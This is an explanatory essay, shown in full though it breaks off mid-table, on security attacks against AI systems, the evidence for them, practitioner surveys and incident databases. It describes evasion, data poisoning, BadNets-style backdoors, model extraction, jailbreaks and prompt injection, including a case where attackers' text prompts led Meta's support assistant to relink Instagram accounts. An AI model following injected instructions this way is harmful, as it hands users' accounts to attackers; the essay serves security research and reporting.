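# Security threats to AI systems: what the evidence shows and the case for standardised reporting

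## What counts as a security threat to an AI system, and what counts as evidence

An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Examples include spam filters, chatbots, face-recognition gates and the software that steers driverless cars. Each contains at least one model, a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The system also includes a lot of ordinary software, such as databases, user accounts, web pages and other programs that act on the output.

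AI systems inherit the security problems of ordinary software and have some of their own. An attacker can tamper with the examples a model learns from, disguise an input, or question a model until its answers reveal how it works. Researchers were studying such attacks well before chatbots became popular. By 2004 they had shown how to get messages past the classifiers in spam filters, and the first known attack through training data dates from 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Far fewer people have documented what attackers do to systems in use. Much of the argument over whether organisations should report attacks on AI in a common format rests on that thinner record.

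An AI model can be written as a function f with parameters w, the numbers set during training. The training data pair inputs X with their correct answers Y, and training adjusts w to bring f(X, w) as close to Y as the designers can get it. After training, the system takes a new input x and returns f(x, w). *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), sorts twelve types of attack by where the attacker intervenes. The four places are the training process, the model itself, the input and the output, which correspond closely to the symbols above.

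### What an attack can damage

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting AI security incidents, takes three security properties from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or programs. Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that authorised users can use a system on demand.

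Membership inference is an attack on confidentiality. A model's error tends to be lower on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. An attacker who has someone's medical record can measure the model's error on it and, if the error is unusually low, conclude that the record was in the training set. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, the attacker also learns that the person has that disease.

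An attack on integrity makes the output wrong in a way that benefits the attacker. One research team printed spectacle frames with a pattern that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. An attacker can reduce availability by sending a model "sponge examples", inputs designed to waste computing resources. These increase energy use and slow down responses, including those to other users.

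The three properties describe types of damage, and one attack can fall under more than one of them. AISI Japan lists prompt injection under all three. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what others call "confidentiality". For generative models, they also add a fourth category, misuse, which covers attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on what the model may produce.

### The main kinds of attack

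In **evasion**, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone. The attacker alters an input x that the system would have handled correctly, and submits a version x* for which f(x*, w) is wrong. This x* is usually called an adversarial example. In photographs, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Altered malware must still run and do its damage. An attacker who knows w can calculate how the output responds to each small change of input and use this to choose the most effective changes. An attacker who can only send queries must either estimate this response, which typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries, or craft x* against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

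**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters pairs in the training data (X, Y) so that training produces different parameters, w*. The attacker may want to spoil the model for everyone. In an early attack on spam filters, the attacker put long runs of words from legitimate mail into the training spam, so the filter began to block legitimate mail too. Or the attacker may want wrong answers on only a few chosen inputs, with other outputs unchanged. Some attackers can set the labels Y, but others can only contribute inputs that somebody else labels, as when antivirus tools label the files that users send to a shared malware service.

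A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and poisoning is a common way to plant one. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind, researchers in 2017 put a small patch on some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned images with the patch to that class. A backdoored model can behave normally on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. But the attacker has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in an input when the model is used.

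**Model extraction**, or model stealing, copies a model's parameters or behaviour through queries. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs, and uses the pairs either to calculate parameters or to train a model that behaves similarly. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers also do it with permission. The attacker may want only the copy, or may use it to develop adversarial examples for a later attack.

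**Prompt injection** concerns language models, the kind behind chatbots. The model receives the application designer's prompt and whatever the user typed or the system fetched as one text. An attacker who can write part of that text can put instructions in it, and the model may follow them. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the system reads for someone else. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on the output. Prompt injection fits the notation a little awkwardly, because it doesn't change w and there is often no single correct f(x, w) from which the output departs.

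How much any of this threatens a given system depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A description of these is called a threat model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including w, and researchers study this case largely as a worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Researchers also distinguish adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place.

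### From weakness to incident

A weakness is a type of fault that can lead to a security error in any product where it appears. One example in OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* is SQL injection, a long-standing fault, found in many products, that lets untrusted text reach a database as a command. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that an attacker could exploit. An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. An AI security incident is an event in which an attack affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system.

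Suppose a supplier sells an image model that spots counterfeit goods in online listings, but the model passes any photograph with a certain striped border. That is one vulnerability. If a seller of fake watches uses the border on marketplace A, and somebody else later uses it on marketplace B, those are two incidents involving the same vulnerability. Marketplace C also has a person check every listing from an account less than a month old, but a bug in its account page lets users edit their joining date. A seller backdates an account, adds the border, and gets a fake listed. This incident depended on two vulnerabilities, one in the model and one in ordinary web code, and fixing either would have prevented it.

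Bieringer and colleagues build their reporting format around this many-to-many relation, with separate but linked entries for vulnerabilities and incidents. The number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents, or to none if nobody exploits it.

Definitions of an incident differ on whether the event must cause harm, and this affects every count. Bieringer and colleagues require harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Under that rule, if a fraudster fools a detector but a bank clerk then stops the fraud, there may have been no incident. A definition that doesn't require harm includes such near misses and makes it possible to ask separately whether an attack took place and whether it harmed anyone. It also produces a longer list with more trivial cases.

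### Failures without attackers, and attacks that use AI

A diagnostic model that misreads a disease missing from its training data has failed, but nobody attacked it. Bieringer and colleagues use a similar case to explain the field in their format that records the attacker's intent. Their formal definition of an incident does not mention an attacker, so the requirement for one comes from that field. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude inaccuracy and other failures that don't involve adversarial use. The broader term "AI flaw" covers any undesired behaviour worth reporting, with or without an attacker.

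Attacks that use AI are also distinct from attacks on AI systems. A criminal who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner uses an AI system as a tool, but the victim is a person. An attack can be both. Using a deepfake to try to fool a face-recognition check counts as an attack on an AI system because the target is one.

Ordinary break-ins are harder to classify. Suppose an intruder enters a company's network through a faulty router and copies the file that holds w. AISI Japan puts such theft outside its scope because the intruder did not interfere with the model's training or operation, or manipulate its inputs or outputs. Yet the owner has lost at least as much as in a successful extraction. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), classifies vulnerabilities by origin: one that exists only because of AI is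 an AI vulnerability, and one that would persist without any AI is a software vulnerability. This test works well enough for vulnerabilities but less well for incidents, which may involve one of each, as on marketplace C. The router theft is then an AI security incident that exploited no AI vulnerability, and two people compiling incident lists in good faith could disagree on whether to include it.

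### How ordinary software faults get reported

Since 1999, vulnerabilities in ordinary software have been catalogued through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public system that gives each reported vulnerability an identifier. Two companies that mention the same CVE number can be confident that they mean the same fault. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme with US government sponsorship, and by 2025 the list held more than 230,000 entries, according to the engineering association IEEE. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)", typically fixed by changing the code. The US National Vulnerability Database reproduces this definition in NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022). Whether faults in a trained model fit the definition is disputed.

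The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The national database links CVE entries to these scores and to the type of weakness involved. It also shows whether the vulnerability is in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited, according to *What Are Software Vulnerabilities and CVEs?*, a teaching page by the software vendor Chainguard. Severity and exploitation are recorded separately, and a vulnerability can score near 10 without ever having caused harm.

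Security faults are usually published after a delay. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, they agree on a time for repair, and the finder then publishes the details. If all goes well, attackers learn of the fault only once a fix exists, but until then customers use a faulty product without knowing it.

### Four grades of evidence

Writing on AI security often runs together things that happened and things that researchers made happen. Vassilev and colleagues are careful about this in most places, but their introduction mentions "well-known cases" in which altered images led to misread stop signs and misidentified people in glasses. Some pages later, stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames appear as the work of research teams. It helps to ask of any attack which of four things somebody has established:

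1. Shown on a research model. The attack works on a model that researchers trained or set up for the purpose.
2. Shown on a deployed system. It works on a product or service that people use, with researchers or testers as the attackers.
3. Used by real attackers. Somebody with a motive of their own has tried it on a system in use.
4. Documented to have caused harm. There is a record of who lost what, and the attack was among the causes.

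MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, adopted a similar scale in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it works in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it works in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that defenders can now filter the catalogue by this scale to set priorities. However, a "demonstrated" technique may not have been tested on a system in use, and the scale has no separate level for harm.

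A result at one grade of evidence does not establish the next, and the reasons differ from step to step. An attack that works on a research model may fail on a deployed system because the researcher could assume away obstacles such as hidden confidence scores, query limits or the use of several models together. Stickers on a road sign have to keep working as distance, angle and light change. In malware and network traffic, methods borrowed from image research can produce an input x* that no working program could match.

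A demonstration on a deployed system shows what people with the researchers' skill and patience can do, but criminals can use other methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, which several US states used for unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues mention masks, deepfakes, and images or videos of other people, but not optimised spectacle frames. The episode therefore puts evasion of face recognition by these methods at the third grade but does not change the grade of the printed frames, because each grade applies to a particular technique and evidence for a crude technique does not carry over to a related, more sophisticated one.

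Evidence that an attack was used also does not establish that it caused harm. The 80,000 figure counts attempts, not losses. A later case comes closer to showing harm. According to US federal prosecutors in 2022, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. But that sum covers the whole scheme, and the account is the prosecution's.

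Attacks do not have to pass through the grades in order. For example, people could think of using wigs as a disguise without any laboratory research. A lack of evidence at the higher grades is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice an attack or may choose not to disclose it.

### Many papers, few incidents

Most of the evidence falls in the lower grades. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 references in the research literature on attacks and defences between 2021 and July 2024. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 incidents. DSIT's 2024 assessment contains 23 case studies, including both real events and proofs of concept, and lists the scarcity of real cases as a limitation.

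Larger figures exist, but they cover other things. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, uses its own selection of 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, linked to 47 AI vendors. That database also includes discrimination and misinformation, which don't require an attacker.

Papers will naturally outnumber incident reports, because a paper brings its writers credit while an incident report mostly embarrasses the company. But this gap is wide enough to need more explanation, and there are at least three possibilities. Attackers may rarely use AI-specific methods when a stolen password will do. Operators may fail to notice attacks, since a wrong answer caused by an attack can look much like any other wrong answer. Or operators may notice attacks and not report them. A common reporting format would help most with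 this third problem. It would do little about undetected attacks, and if attacks are simply rare, it would mainly provide better grounds for believing so.

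## A survey of 139 practitioners: how often they met attacks

Companies may not disclose attacks on their AI systems, but their staff may mention them in an anonymous questionnaire. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of the respondents, 17.3% reported what the questionnaire called a "circumvention" of their AI. Only 3.6% described something the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful.

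### How the researchers asked

The questionnaire had 32 questions. Participants named their most pressing security problems in their own words before reading about any particular attack. They then said whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their "AI based workflows, products or systems". Those who answered yes said how many they had experienced and described the most severe one.

Participants then read short descriptions of six unnamed threats, rated how relevant each was to their work and explained why. Five were real attacks: poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing. The researchers made up the sixth, a change to the training data that would "delete an untrained model", as a sanity check. Participants rated it well below every real attack, although a few found it worrying. So most of them were not calling everything relevant, but the check did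 not test whether they would recognise an attack on their own system.

Two of the researchers sorted the free-text answers into categories and counted only the categories they both chose. On the reasons for relevance, their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent for short and often cryptic replies.

The researchers recruited participants first from their own contacts, then through direct messages in online communities for practitioners, including one centred on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing models against attacks. Fewer than half of the participants were working on projects with models already in production, and outsiders have little chance to attack a model before it is released.

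### What 24 people had met

Twenty-four participants had experienced a circumvention, eight of them more than four times. Nine of the 24 gave no usable description. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed were unrelated to machine learning, though they were not sure. Four described ordinary cyberattacks: two thefts of computing resources, an interception of traffic between two workflows, and a botnet.

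The remaining five cases were three of evasion and two of poisoning. One evasion case came from recruitment, where "users spam to optimize their strategy for job search". The other two concerned driverless vehicles whose image-recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without an attacker, these are AI flaws, not security incidents. One poisoning case was a vague remark about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work and harmed the models.

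The jobseekers' evasion and the labellers' poisoning reach the third grade of evidence, use by real attackers, though only on anonymous testimony. Both methods were crude and required no calculation or knowledge of the model's parameters. The labelling case falls short of the fourth grade because the participant did not say who lost what.

The true number in this sample could be as low as 3 without the two vehicle cases, or as high as 20 if all the vague replies and data breaches involved attacks on models. It could be higher still, because people with several circumventions described only one. Some participants mentioned further cases when they explained their ratings. One had watched users try out comments to learn which ones triggered the spam and abuse filters, and share what they found. Another had seen poisoning and evasion, but in a penetration test, where the attackers are hired.

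These practitioners worried more about conventional security problems, such as access control, than about attacks on machine learning. The researchers tagged 35 answers to the opening question as conventional security and 21 as attacks on machine learning. The largest group, with 52 tags, was about data, and many of those answers were too vague to classify further. About half of the participants (49.6%) rated the risk of an attack on their AI in the next twelve months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

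### What the percentages can support

The 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 24% for any circumvention and 1.5% to 8% for attacks on machine learning, but these would hold only if the 139 were a random sample, and people chose whether to take part. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their absence probably pushes the rate up. Another declined for reasons of confidentiality, which may push it down. About 35 participants were academics without industry experience. If none of them had met a circumvention, the rate among the others would be 23%.

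The survey also counted people rather than companies, and two colleagues could report the same event, so 17.3% is not the share of companies attacked. It is not a yearly rate either, because the question had no time limit.

Undetected attacks are a harder problem. In a later survey, the same group asked practitioners to estimate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and spread so evenly around it that the researchers judged them useless for analysis. Practitioners may have been guessing. If so, a "no" to the question about circumventions shows only that the participant knew of none.

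The survey is evidence that people had used simple methods to attack deployed AI systems, and that conventional break-ins were at least as common in this sample. It is not a reasonable basis for an industry-wide rate.

### What predicted exposure

Grosse and colleagues found that none of the factors they tested predicted who had encountered a circumvention. These were the organisation's size, industry and length of time using machine learning, and the participant's role and knowledge. With 24 positive cases, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The outcome also counted stolen computing power together with sabotaged labels, which would make it harder to detect any factor that mattered only for attacks on models.

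Organisations with more protective measures had used AI for longer, expected more attacks and were more likely to have experienced a circumvention. This may be because companies add protection after an attack, or because some of the measures, such as security testing and incident response, help people notice attacks. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

Participants who had studied attacks on machine learning also rated the real attacks as more relevant. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern was associated with an education in security but not with one in machine learning. Five of the 12 had come across vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but those vulnerabilities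 may not have been exploited. Of the 15 students in the academic half of the study, nine had learned about attacks on websites from capture-the-flag contests, a kind of security puzzle, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way.

### Why an attack seemed relevant or not

Poisoning received the highest ratings for relevance. It was also listed first, and the researchers, who could not randomise the order, suspected that participants had tired by the later attacks. An older study makes the result more credible. In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing and only two adversarial examples. Publicity may have influenced these answers, as the interviewers suspected that people remembered Tay, a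 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models, and one security analyst called such attacks "futuristic". The interviews took place before chatbots became widespread, and they recorded which attacks worried staff rather than how often attacks occurred.

The 139 participants gave mostly practical reasons for worrying about an attack or dismissing it. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 mentions), that the attack did not fit their use of AI (9), or that nobody would have a motive (8). The objections to evasion were similar. For membership inference, 21 mentions concerned a data breach, while nine participants had no sensitive data to lose. Some feared losing intellectual property through model stealing. Others offered no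 way to query their models, or replaced them so often that a copy would soon be worthless.

These reasons are sensible, and they show why a general ranking of attacks is of limited use to a particular company. But they depend on participants being right about who has access. The labellers who sabotaged their work had access because labelling the data was their job.

### Assumed and actual access

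For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to choose one AI project and say what third parties could see or change in it. They then compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers. In the most common arrangement (32.8%), third parties could submit inputs and see outputs but had no access to the training data or parameters. Another 25.1% allowed no access at all.

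| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Share of practitioners reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Model parameters; ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | Training data; ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |

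About a quarter of participants skipped at least one access question, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Still, few systems in practice give outsiders white-box access.

The researchers also concluded that papers assume too many queries. Of 11 black-box evasion methods, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The researchers found that 28.8% of systems allowed at least 100 queries, so the gap is smaller than comparing the ranges suggests. The gap is wider for model extraction, where 10 of 40 papers needed more than 100,000 queries and about 17% of practitioners allowed that many.

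Poisoning papers mostly assume that the attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data. To estimate roughly how much an attacker could reach, the researchers asked practitioners how much of their data came from public sources, and found that shares in this range were the least common. The questionnaire may partly explain this result, because its answer options, as printed, jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", with no option for a practitioner with 20% public data.

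Even where access is restricted, an attacker could tamper with a model before the practitioner obtains it. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. Practitioners could also report only the access they knew about. The questionnaire repeated the question about circumventions, but the researchers published no new rate.

### Newer surveys and their wording

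Recent industry surveys are larger, and their rates range from 13% to 86%. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of organisations reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach. All 600 organisations in the study had already suffered some kind of data breach, so the figure doesn't apply to organisations in general. If a third of all organisations had a data breach in a year, 13% of that third would be about 4% of the total. The actual share that had a breach depends heavily on what counts as one. In the UK's official *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large ones reported a breach. The most common type of attack in that survey was phishing, whereas each of IBM's cases involved thousands of compromised records.

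A year later the figure had risen to 21%, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Random samples of this size would not usually differ that much by chance, though wider use of AI could explain much of the rise. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of AI security incidents were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (also 27%). These are weaknesses in the systems around a model, so many of the incidents may not have exploited any weakness in the model itself.

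The wording of a question affects how many people report an attack, even when the respondents stay the same. Gartner (2025) asked 302 security leaders about the previous twelve months. Twenty-nine per cent reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, 32% an attack through an application's prompt, and 62% a deepfake attack. The 32% covers any "major or minor attack", according to *GMs*, a page by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks that quotes the result, so it may include attacks that caused no breach. Many of the deepfakes were used to try to deceive people, so they were attacks that use AI rather than attacks on it.

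Broader categories of incident can produce higher rates, but differences between samples matter too. Cisco (2025) found that 86% of organisations had experienced "AI-related security incidents" in a year, a figure that includes AI-enhanced social engineering and attempted data poisoning. The sample comprised more than 8,000 business and security leaders, according to Voice&Data's *World cybersecurity readiness stalls as AI risks surge*. The *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), by the security company Lakera, also used a broad category that included biased outputs, which need no attacker, yet only 15% of its respondents reported an incident.

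| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Any circumvention of their AI, at any time | 17.3% |
| Grosse and colleagues | The same 139 | A described attack on machine learning | 3.6% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations | An incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organisations | A breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% |
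| Gartner | 302 security leaders | An attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% |
| Cisco | Over 8,000 leaders | Any AI-related security incident | 86% |

The differences between surveys are clearest for data poisoning. Two of the 139 practitioners (1.4%) described it. In IBM's 2025 study, 15% of the organisations with an AI incident reported poisoning, or about 2% of all the breached organisations. Yet 26% of 3,001 security managers in the UK and US reported it for a single year in a survey by the company IO, according to IT Brief UK's *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* (2025). IBM's and IO's results appeared within two months of each other, so growth since 2022 can't explain the gap between them. Poisoning is also hard to notice, so it would help to know how these managers found out about it. After Grosse and colleagues asked participants to describe what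 had happened, only five of the 24 reported circumventions remained as possible attacks on machine learning. The same group later collected incidents one by one.

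## A collection of 32 incidents, and the databases that followed

In 2024, Grosse and colleagues published a collection of 32 incidents, some taken from earlier reports and others described to them anonymously. For each incident, they recorded the attacker's target and goal, the causes, and what might have prevented it. Some incidents involved reverse-engineering an existing model, and others involved failures in the perception software of driverless vehicles. Two similar vehicle failures in the earlier survey had no clear attacker, so inclusion in the collection does not by itself show that an attack took place.

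Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established practice in security or in privacy-enhancing technology (methods for using data without exposing it). Remedies for these failures already exist. For direct attacks on a model, Grosse and colleagues concluded that access control may help somewhat, but there was little scientific work on best practice.

Access control determines who can query a model, see its outputs or change its training data, and most attacks on models need at least one of these kinds of access. But a public chatbot has to accept text from strangers, and access control does little against insiders, such as the labellers who sabotaged their own work.

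Grosse and colleagues also found that published incidents lacked crucial information about the company and its AI application. Without it, they could not study the attackers' motives thoroughly and often could not tell how the incident could have been avoided. Anonymity probably makes this worse, because a company that will describe an attack only if nobody can identify it has to leave out the product and often the model. Other companies need those details to judge whether they are exposed. Thirty-two cases collected this way can show that a cause exists but not how common it is.

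### What attackers did

A recent case shows how much can depend on what an AI system has access to. Meta used an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram for customer service and account recovery. Attackers used plain text prompts to get it to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the attackers supplied, which let them reset passwords and bypass the identity check. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and company disclosures about such risks, the victims included everyday users and the former Obama White House account.

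The Instagram attack reaches the fourth grade of evidence, documented harm, though nobody has put a figure on it. The attackers didn't need to know the model's parameters, but they did need an assistant that could change an account's email address. Without that permission, the chatbot could still have been fooled, but nobody would have lost an account that way. Access control would therefore have helped by limiting what the assistant could do, even with the chat open to everyone.

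Older cases come from Tuovinen and Halunen's *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024). In November 2023, they searched six public databases, four about AI and two about cybersecurity in general, for real events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all of these criteria. Another 27 partly met them, most of them demonstrations by people without malicious intent, and eight had too little detail to judge.

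The most costly of the six was a fraud against a Chinese local government's tax system, which used face recognition to control access. The attackers hijacked the camera, replacing the live picture with images prepared in advance. Once inside the system, they obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices.

In another case, attackers replaced a package required by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious program. An unknown number of people downloaded it. Tuovinen and Halunen counted this as an attack on an AI component, but the attackers exploited no weakness in a model, and the same method works on any software library.

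The other four incidents happened on social media. Users provoked the chatbot Tay into posting abuse, and others used prompt injection to make a Twitter bot called remoteli.io follow their instructions. People also got COVID-19 disinformation past Facebook's filters by making small changes to posts, and a suicide video past TikTok's by uploading many versions of it. The only harm in the remoteli.io case was that the bot behaved in ways its owner had not intended. Without that case and the PyTorch one, the count falls to four.

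Tuovinen and Halunen took the small number of incidents as a sign that the problem was then small, but accepted that they had probably missed some. They had searched most of the databases by keyword, and the two general ones offered no easy way to pick out cases involving AI. The search also predates the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps and use other software.

Three years later, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, still describe documented operational incidents as relatively few. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks optimised against a model. However, they cite a 2023 paper and the 32-incident collection for this, and Grosse is one of their two lead authors, so the claim is more a restatement of the earlier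 evidence than a new finding.

### Six databases and their entries

Several organisations now keep public lists of AI incidents or vulnerabilities. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections as they stood in June 2024. The table covers six of them and adds later information on how the OECD monitor and AVID work.

| Database | Where entries come from | What qualifies | Reproducible? | Entries, June 2024 |
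|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News articles | Harm, or plausible future harm, from any AI system | No | Over 1,000 |
| AI Incident Database | News and research papers; the public can submit | Ethical and security incidents, including attacks that use AI | No | 691 |
| AVID | News and papers at first; now mainly software vulnerabilities and test results | Failures of general-purpose AI, with or without an attacker | Not in 2024; some newer entries are | 48 |
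| huntr | Registered users | Ordinary software vulnerabilities | Yes | Over 1,000 |
| AI Risk Database | Direct submissions | AI security only | Yes | 4 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | News and research papers | Attacks on AI and with AI, both real and demonstrated | No | 22 |

An entry is reproducible if it has enough detail for someone else to recreate the fault. The two databases that met this standard in June 2024, huntr and the AI Risk Database, rely on submissions. People who find a fault can give the version they tested and the steps they took. Journalists usually write about what happened to the victims, and may never learn which model was involved. As Bieringer and colleagues point out, the AI Incident Database does not require the information readers need to tell whether other systems are vulnerable.

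The reproducible entries mostly concern faults that attackers may never have exploited, while the databases of real events seldom include instructions for recreating them. The reports in the 32-incident collection are not reproducible either, and they are anonymous.

#### The OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the largest of the six. It uses a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. One language model discards those that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The two models then classify each article in the same way, and the event takes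 the most common label.

Under the OECD's definitions, an incident involves actual harm, a hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and neither requires an attacker. In early December 2026, the 17 newest complete entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* were six incidents and eleven hazards. The hazards included Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and a warning about AI from the head of MI6. None of the 17 entries described a specific attack on an AI system.

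The labels don't always follow the definitions. One of the six incidents was a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI-generated pictures. Bank staff and police stepped in before the 81-year-old target suffered any financial harm, and the scammer used AI rather than attacking it.

#### AVID

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, comes from a US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. When Tuovinen and Halunen examined it, they found one entry whose details were only placeholder text, another whose text described a different case, and one case listed both as a vulnerability and as a report. The database also included failures with little bearing on security, such as ChatGPT ignoring a user's rules about which words to use.

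The alliance has since rebuilt the database, which now covers general-purpose AI and the software around it and keeps the older records as legacy entries. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the alliance has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. New entries are all "reports", each recording one occurrence of a failure, which can be a test result.

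### Growth in entries

In June 2024, Bieringer and colleagues counted over 1,000 entries in the OECD monitor and 48 in AVID. By early December 2026 the OECD's total was about 19,660, and a single AVID release had added 277 reports, according to Majumdar. If AVID's figures were counts of attacks, they would mean that attacks had risen almost sevenfold.

AVID has grown mostly by importing reports from other sources, including many of the 277 reports. The first 58 entries in its list for 2026 are CVE records that others published between September 2024 and April 2025. Only two of the 58 titles mention prompt injection, and most of the others name conventional faults such as missing authorisation checks.

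The database lists a series of jailbreaks, then the results of garak, a program that tries many known attacks on a language model. The alliance made a separate entry for each type of test, so Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 accounts for at least 50 entries, all dated 20 February 2026. The results are useful to anyone choosing a model, and others with access to the same model can repeat the tests. But the entries come from testers rather than criminals, and their number depends on how many tests the testers choose to run.

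New tools make it even easier to add entries. One drafts a report from a web page when given its address, so people don't have to fill in a long form. The number of entries can therefore rise without any change in what attackers do.

The growth of the OECD's incident monitor is harder to interpret. The monitor added about 330 entries a month during 2025, or 11 a day, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's description of its method includes two undated averages, around 10 and around 30 a day. The pace may have almost tripled, or the two averages may measure different things.

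More harm from AI could explain part of the increase, but so could more news about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In November 2024 it also replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has been reclassifying earlier events with them, which could change past totals as well.

Some evidence suggests that attacks themselves are increasing. Pustozerova and colleagues plot the OECD total beside incidents that another collection tagged as involving AI security or a known vulnerability. They conclude that attacks on AI agents are increasing, and that a significant fraction of incidents involving language models and agents are security-related. The tagged incidents are a better guide than the total because they exclude robot announcements and exam cheating, but they still omit attacks that nobody reported.

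### Why reports do not give a rate

An incident rate is the number of attacks divided by a measure of AI use, such as the number of systems in use or the number of queries they answer. None of the six databases provides such a measure. The OECD's share of AI news is divided by the number of news events, so a month with many product launches would lower the share even if attackers were just as active.

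The number of attacks is also missing. If A is the number of attacks, the number of entries R is roughly

R = A × d × p × k

where d is the share of attacks that operators notice, p is the share of noticed attacks that become public, and k is the average number of entries per published attack. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts in each of two years. In the second year operators have better monitoring, journalists are more interested in AI, and a database splits some stories into two entries.

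| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
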